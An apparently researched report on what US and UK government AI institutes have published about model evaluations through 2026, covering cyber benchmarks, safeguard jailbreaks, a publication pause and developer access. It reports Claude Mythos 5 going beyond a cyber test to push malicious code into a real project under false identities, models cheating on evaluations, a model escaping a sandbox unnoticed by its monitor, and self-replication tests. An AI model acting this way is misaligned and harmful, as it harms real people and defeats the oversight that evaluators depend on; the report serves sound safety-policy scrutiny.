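To compare overall ability, CAISI used a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

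Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ again turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated θ and δ from a table of which models solved which tasks, then converted θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. A single score doesn't show how the gaps between models vary by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but scored an estimated 32% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

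On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, including some that were not public, and estimated the lag at eight months. Because CAISI published its result, readers could check DeepSeek's account against it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in more detail. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit (a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw) over as many as 300 messages. CAISI inferred that the safeguards depend partly on whether a request sounds malicious. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

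The assessment also includes a little of the information missing for earlier Claude models. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and several American models sensitive questions about biology, and found that GLM-5.2 answered more of them, in greater detail. The American models in its safeguard and security tests were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, all with their public safeguards switched on. The biology test measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It is therefore evidence about Claude's refusals, but provides little evidence of how much Claude could help someone make a weapon.

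### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23 and updated it in August. It appears to be their first joint report on a named model since the one on o1. It is much shorter than the 2024 reports and covers only cyberattacks.

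The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice.

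Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, gives that model 21.4% on the same benchmark. The institutes did not explain the difference. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20.

The second test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Starting with access to the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in ten attempts, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, and if the average includes that run, the other nine attempts averaged about step 15.

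The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also said the range was easier than a real network because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company. The two best models in earlier tests had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts.

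Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes ran the American models with some protections switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities, not the risk from the public versions.

### Testing without the developer's help

The US institute, CAISI, doesn't need a developer's agreement to test a model with public weights. It downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It tested DeepSeek's models in the same way. Neither company had to grant early access, so neither could threaten to withdraw it over embarrassing results.

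Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because its weights were not yet public when the institutes published their results. The institutes wrote that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited which tests they could run, which suggests they used a version hosted by someone else. They did not say who hosted it or whether Moonshot helped. UK AISI planned to test the model again, on the same basis as other open-weight models, once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

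American companies cooperated with the reports on Chinese models. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had system-level safeguards disabled and were not available to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. CAISI still published the model's scores, including 57.2% on ExploitBench, the highest of the models it compared. So the institute can publish scores from a restricted Claude model, at least when the report is about another company's model.

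Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3 and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, so the separate government assessment by CAISI is more useful. CAISI also rated the model highly for its cyber abilities.

### American models since December 2024

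The institute appears to have published no report devoted to an American model since the one on o1. The list of its news on NIST's website included none in early December 2026, but that list omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit other reports too. NIST's September 2025 post about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic came closest, but it contained no test results.

The institute has continued to publish on methods. It recently released a draft guide to measuring "SI-driven uplift", which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Anthropic also measured uplift in its biology trials, so the institute is advising others on how to run this kind of test while its own results for Claude remain unpublished.

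It has, however, published some scores for Claude Opus 4. The model was one of the comparisons in the first DeepSeek report, and CAISI printed its results again in the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 46.9% | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% | 65.6% | 42.2% | 50.5% |
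| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 63.0% | 42.6% | 56.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 78.8% | 86.9% | 71.2% | 83.8% |

These results almost certainly don't come from the government tests before Opus 4's release in May 2025. GPT-5 came out that August, so CAISI must have made the comparison later, most likely with the public version of Opus 4.

CAISI's scores are still a useful check on Anthropic's. Anthropic counted 22 of 39 Cybench challenges (56%) as solved by Opus 4, with 30 attempts at each. CAISI's score of 46.9% is roughly what one would expect if it allowed fewer attempts or averaged over them. Opus 4 ranked first of the four models on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, and third on the other, Cybench.

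None of the benchmarks in the table measures how much a model helps with chemical or biological weapons. CAISI did not choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the American models for the first DeepSeek report, and the model does not appear in the score tables for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

### Completed and published evaluations

The "more than 40" evaluations that NIST mentioned in May 2026 is a count of completed evaluations, not published reports. Some were of unreleased models, and no public report covers those. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) nonetheless describes the figure as a "public track record".

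By the date of NIST's statement, the institute had published about six reports on named models. Three appeared in late 2024, including the exercise on Llama 3.1, and three covered Chinese models. Counting the three DeepSeek models in the first of those separately brings the total to eight, which is less than a fifth of the evaluations. NIST did not define "evaluation", and it may have counted several tests of one model or included the models used for comparison. On any likely count, most of the work had not been published before the White House intervened.

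The unpublished tests probably include those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, unless NIST counted only work done after the institute became CAISI in June 2025.

### The June 2026 order

In early May 2026 the government seemed to be expanding its testing through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. The Commerce Department then removed their details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

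On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. According to a letter by Senator Ted Budd (2026), the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models and decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments, including with developers and researchers.

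The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether CISA was ready for this role. The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

A week after the president signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the US institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The institute would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work that the institute was already doing.

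The reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. That worry is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the details of a biology test, but a weaker reason to withhold every result, because the institutes had published cyber scores in 2024 without describing how to repeat the attacks on real targets.

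The White House did not publicly confirm or explain the instruction. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Neither the White House nor the institute immediately answered Gizmodo's questions.

### Objections from Congress

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on June 26. He supported giving the NSA a role but wanted it to work with the institute. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". Budd's office issued a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), four days later.

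Budd cited two of the institute's reports, both about DeepSeek. He argued for publication mainly by pointing to competition with China, and he did not ask for the results of any particular American model.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask what justified blocking the institute's reports and removing the documents on its testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also objected to the turnover in the institute's leadership. Collin Burns had lost the top job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, had left in July.

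Khanna's main complaint about the reports themselves was that the institute had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. Its later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results. But CAISI published the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation a month before the executive order, so the June instruction can't be why it left them out.

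Khanna asked for answers by September 1. No public reply to either letter has been found.

### Reports published after the order

CAISI began assessing GLM-5.2 after the reported instruction. Z.ai released the model on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s story. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed.

The instruction may have been temporary. Gizmodo's account describes a pause while officials implemented the executive order, and they could have lifted it by mid-July, perhaps partly in response to Budd's letter. But they had not finished implementing the order by then, since the White House completed the testing framework only in August.

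It seems more likely that officials exempted Chinese open-weight models or never meant the instruction to cover them. The AI Action Plan directed the institute to publish on Chinese models, and classifying the testing protects less when anyone can download and test the model. Every report published after June fits this explanation, but so does every report from the 18 months before. It is therefore impossible to tell from the reports whether the instruction prevented any publication about an American model.

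A short pause would also be hard to detect from the publication dates. The institute published nothing on a named model for 77 days before the GLM-5.2 report, but the previous gap, from December 2025 to May 2026, lasted 140 days.

ABC News was therefore too broad in November when it said the institute had "stopped publishing its research", because the institute had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 less than two months earlier. ABC also made a narrower claim in the same story, about reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, and that claim could be true of American models. The White House did not respond to ABC's specific questions about the institute.

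### The undisclosed testing framework

CBS News (2026) also reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework for the new voluntary tests, which it had finalised in August. Outsiders therefore can't check what the companies agreed to, which agency tests which models, or whether anyone may publish the results.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, later refused in a letter to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

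## What the UK institute has published about Claude since 2024

The UK institute has published much more about American models than the US institute has, and in 2026 it reported on three Claude models by name. It has published no report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4, but some of its other research includes results for them.

### The policy on publishing

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". The department was more guarded in the passage on sharing information, where it wrote that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public.

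The paper contains reasons both for and against publishing. Ministers wanted government tests partly because nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own results, and private government results don't give the public that check. But ministers also argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A detailed report could reveal some of that knowledge.

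The institute described its own policy three months later in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results and to restrict what it released about national security, companies' proprietary information and other sensitive matters. It also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, presumably because a developer who knew the tests could prepare a model for them.

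The policy has no criteria for choosing which results to publish, no timetable, and no promise to report on every model. The restriction on proprietary information also lets the institute withhold a result for a developer's commercial reasons, even if publishing it would not help an attacker.

Under the policy, the institute gives developers feedback on their models but does not guarantee its accuracy, and developers remain responsible for their release decisions. Nothing in the policy limits this feedback to what the institute publishes, though the institute did not state that developers get fuller results than the public. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also feed into "day‑to‑day engagement" with AI companies, national security partners and other governments.

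The institute said in the same policy that it lacked the capacity to test every model. It chose models by their estimated risk, which it judged roughly by how much computing power was used in training and how accessible the model was expected to be. If it still chose models this way in May 2025, it had a reason to test Claude Opus 4 and skip the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

On November 13, 2024, AISI wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". Six days later, it withheld its biology findings from the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

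### Anonymous and pooled results

The institute's first published results, in a February 2024 policy document, did not name any models. AISI reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It also reported that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours.

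In May 2024, the institute published test results for models that it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) notes that the results were partial and that the institute said only that the models came from "major labs". Tech.eu counted five models, but in October the institute said it had reported on four. Because the models were anonymous, readers could learn roughly what leading models could do but could not compare a result with the developer's own account of the same model.

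AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, pools test results on a much larger scale. AISI described it as its "first public analysis of the trends" in those results. It draws on two years of research into more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 during those two years, so the institute's results for them probably contributed to the trends. A trend across 30 systems can show how quickly models are improving at a dangerous skill, but not whether a particular model was close to one of Anthropic's thresholds when the company chose safeguards for it.

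### Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 the institute published a paper on RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without help, such as renting servers and obtaining its own weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested, with a Pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that models were improving quickly.

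This result is relevant to autonomy, one of the three domains in which the institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release. But the paper came out about two months after the model, so the researchers could have used the public version.

A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* included both models as comparisons. One chart covers hacking challenges at the non-expert and apprentice levels, the two levels used in the 2024 joint reports. Its caption lists "Claude 4 Opus", which must be Claude Opus 4. Another chart, whose caption lists "Sonnet 3.7", shows how far models got in "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the institutes later used for Kimi K3. The post's text gives no score for either model.

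The Opus 4 results may date from around the model's release, either from the unpublished tests of May 2025 or from tests of the public model soon afterwards. The institute ran each challenge ten times for models up to Opus 4 but only five times for GPT-5 and later models. If it had tested all the models together in 2026, it would probably have run each challenge the same number of times for every model.

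The Claude 3.7 Sonnet results were more likely produced later. Every other model on that chart except GPT-4o came out in autumn 2025 or afterwards, so the institute probably added the two older models to show how much had changed.

AISI also wrote that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so if AISI tested it on these tasks, the model failed them all. This is the closest thing to a public government finding on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it is mildly reassuring. The same inference doesn't extend to Opus 4, which came out in May.

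Both sets of results may understate what the models could do. The institute limited Opus 4 to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at a challenge. It limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 10 million on the simulated network, compared with 100 million for the newest models. The institute later found that raising such limits changes which tasks a model can solve.

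On November 26, 2025, UK AISI published its own post on alignment tests of three later Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Anthropic had summarised the institute's sabotage tests in the Opus 4.5 card two days earlier.

### Reports on named Claude models in 2026

All four of the institute's main 2026 publications on named Claude models concern the Mythos line, Anthropic's most powerful:

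| Published | Model | Subject | Main number | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | 73% success on expert-level tasks | Early access, but the model had no general release |
| May | Newer snapshot of Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Not stated |
| August | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions during a cyber test | 9 of 43 runs | No |
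| December | Mythos 5.2 | How easily monitors can catch a model | 45% of escape attempts succeeded unnoticed | Yes |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected users. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* states that the institute had early access. The institute did not say whether it tested the model before or after the announcement.

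Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with more tokens.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and later concluded the same about Kimi K3. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks.

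In May, the institute reported that a newer snapshot with the same name completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With ten attempts, the standard error on each success rate is about 15 percentage points, so the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement.

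The institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

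In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by an unintended route can score higher than its hacking skill warrants, so the scores may also be too high.

#### The July incident with Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, describes a test that had gone wrong a week earlier. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. They had given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was common in tests of a model's full ability.

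In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine involved Claude Mythos 5, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm.

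These tests took place after the model's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) dates the release of Mythos 5 to June 9, almost seven weeks before the incident. However, the institute tested the model with the filters off, a form that Anthropic did not offer commercially.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. All the runs used the same difficult challenge, and in some of them a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, since the model sometimes misbehaved with correct prompts too.

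The institute and Anthropic each published a further investigation on October 23. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons for believing this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The second finding makes it harder to dismiss the incident as a simple misunderstanding. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

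Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. Readers can compare the two accounts of this incident, but they have only Anthropic's for the 2025 tests. The institute published its first report within a week, although the incident reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the model. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

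#### The December report on monitoring

The institute's latest report on a Claude model is *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published on December 2. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions, its written reasoning, or both. The institute calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked monitorability through the institute's pre-deployment tests. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

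*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports the results of an experiment in which the researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

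The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure better measures its ability to evade the monitor, while the 16% figure is closer to how often it did so when asked. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In a separate pre-deployment test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, as with Sonnet 4.5.

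The institute still keeps some models anonymous. The newest model in the sandbox experiment appears only under the code name DERWENT, with a figure of 32%, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute did not disclose whose model it is. The institute's report does name one company's previously unreleased model, which had launched by then.

### Access since September 2026

The institute can publish pre-release results only if developers give it their models, and in September 2026 that access became uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month without first submitting it to the institute. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including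 foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

The institute could at least have tested Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, after its release, though Fable's safeguards would have made it hard to measure the model's full ability in cyberattacks or biology.

On September 24, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) relays this in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped pause the US institute's publications in June.

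A senior US official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official explained, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the two institutes tested Claude models jointly in 2024 and 2025, so a rule that the Americans go first would be a change.

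The request also affected less restricted models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on September 22. Anthropic declined to comment to *Politico*, and the White House did not reply. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

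The institute had also paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The US request is a better explanation than the pause for why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. *Politico* reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request. The pause is an unlikely explanation because Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September.

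The December report shows that the institute has since regained access to at least one unreleased Claude model. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the institute must have received the pre-release version by then, less than seven weeks after *Politico*'s story. The US government may have tested the model first, as it had asked to, but neither government has published the order of the tests. It is also unclear whether the UK institute ever received Mythos 5.1 or had Opus 5.5 before its release.

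## Why no joint report followed in 2025

Government testers examined most of Anthropic's leading models between 2024 and 2026, but published far more about some than others. The table includes three models from other companies for comparison.

| Model | Release | Government testers | Who published findings | Detail given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | UK institute, which shared its results with the US institute | Nobody | None |
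| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct. 22, 2024 | Both | Both, jointly, on Nov. 19 | About fifty pages of methods and scores |
| OpenAI o1 | Dec. 5, 2024 | Both | Both, jointly, on Dec. 18 | Full technical report with scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb. 24, 2025 | Both | Nobody | One paragraph from Anthropic, without results |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | Both | Anthropic, in September, on safeguards only | Four sentences in the card, then an outline of weaknesses in the safeguards |
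| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug. 2025 | US institute, after release | US institute, on Sept. 30 | Scores on 19 benchmarks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept. 2025 | UK institute | UK institute, in Anthropic's card | Short summary of misalignment tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | Both | UK institute, in Anthropic's card and its own post | Results on sabotage, none on weapons |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Both | Both, jointly, on July 23 | Short report with cyberattack scores |

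Neither the two institutes nor Anthropic appear to have explained why the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 led to no joint report. Anthropic's two system cards, NIST's announcements and the September 2025 posts about the partnership give no reason, so any account of the reasons is a hypothesis.

It is unclear whether the institutes wrote a report and kept it private or never wrote one. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI described preparing a report as the last step of their testing procedure, so an internal report on the 2025 results may well exist.

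The US institute seems to have published no report devoted to any American model since the one on o1, so an explanation that applies only to Claude would not account for the lack of reports on OpenAI's later models. Any explanation must also be consistent with the fact that testing continued.

### Political change in Washington

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, five weeks before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He repealed Biden's AI order on his first day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The repeal left the US institute in place, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but removed a policy the institute had used to justify its work with developers. When NIST announced the memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said the evaluations would build on Biden's order and on commitments companies had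 made to his administration.

The institute then lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had led it for a year and overseen the agreements with both companies. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that she left in early February and that her departure put the institute's direction under Trump in doubt.

On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire many of the staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency. Fortune reported that up to 500 of roughly 3,400 employees could lose their jobs. The administration was targeting probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two at an agency or recently promoted. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably in this group. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted". Anthropic released Claude 3.7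 Sonnet on February 24.

These stories were about planned cuts and don't show how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs. "Gutted" was probably too strong, because the institute still had enough people to test Claude Opus 4 that spring.

If the institutes had kept to their 2024 schedule, reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 would both have come out at bad times for a small government office to publish a long document about AI safety. In 2024, the institutes published their reports 28 days after the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. On the same schedule, a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have come out between March 9 and March 24, just after the director's departure and the news of the firings. A report on Opus 4 would have come out between June 4 and June 19, just after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US institute's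 new name and mission on June 3.

The institute published little of any kind in these months. NIST's list of the institute's news has only two entries between the o1 report of December 2024 and the September 2025 post about Anthropic and OpenAI. They are draft guidelines and a post on the hijacking of AI agents, both from January 2025. The list is incomplete, but a gap of about eight months looks more like a general slowdown than a decision about Claude.

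However, disruption alone can't explain why the institute published nothing from its pre-release tests of Opus 4. By the end of September 2025, it had recovered enough to publish its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which included scores for the public version of Opus 4 as a comparison.

The institute's new mission better explains the lack of a joint report. The administration had told the institute to publish on Chinese models, but apparently gave it no such instruction about American ones. According to Axios, people expected the institute to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI development. A detailed government account of how to jailbreak an American company's model would have done little to advance that goal.

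The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. No public document from 2025 shows an official telling the institute to withhold a report on Claude. Politics in Washington also can't directly explain why the British government published nothing.

### Sensitive results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 were closer to dangerous capabilities than the 2024 models. In February 2025, Anthropic thought its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, and in May it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. The UK institute had withheld its biology findings on two weaker models, so it was unlikely to publish such findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Opus 4.

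The US institute's biology results might also have become harder to publish. In 2024 it used the public LAB-Bench questions. By February 2025, Anthropic considered the four LAB-Bench categories in its own tests "saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the test to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. To get a more informative result, testers would have had to ask about work closer to weapons, which would have given them more reason to keep the answers private.

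Yet Anthropic published many of its own results in the same areas. Besides the biology scores, it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy hacking challenges and four of 13 medium ones. The model also stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks of up to 48 machines, using software that handled the low-level details of an attack.

Anthropic published Opus 4's scores in five categories of hacking challenge. The model solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, five of 15 medium ones and three of 14 hard ones, or 31 of 58 in total. One of these was the first network challenge a Claude model had solved without such software. Anthropic concluded that the model's cyber abilities did not pose a catastrophic risk. If Anthropic could publish these figures safely, the institutes could probably have published similar ones.

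Autonomy results are even less likely to help an attacker. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.440 and well below the 0.6 that would have prompted the company to look more closely. None of the four staff members it asked thought Opus 4 could replace a junior researcher. The institutes had published results on software and AI development in both 2024 reports, and there is no obvious security reason for them to have stopped.

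A government score may still be more sensitive than a company's, because officials sometimes design tests around secret knowledge of weapons or attacks, and even a score alone could hint at what specialists worry about. But in 2024 the UK institute left out its biology findings and published the rest, so sensitivity can explain a report with gaps much more easily than the lack of any report.

Later events also count against it as a general explanation. In 2026, the UK institute published cyberattack results for Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model than Opus 4.

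### The developer's consent and the terms of the agreements

Anthropic may have had the right to approve publication, and may have withheld approval. The memorandums of understanding are not public, so nobody outside the parties can check whether they include such a right. US AISI and UK AISI did acknowledge in 2024 that their agreements with developers limited what further tests they could run.

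The US institute's later reports fit this explanation well. They covered only Chinese models whose weights the developers had released or were about to release, so the developers had little power to make confidentiality a condition of testing.

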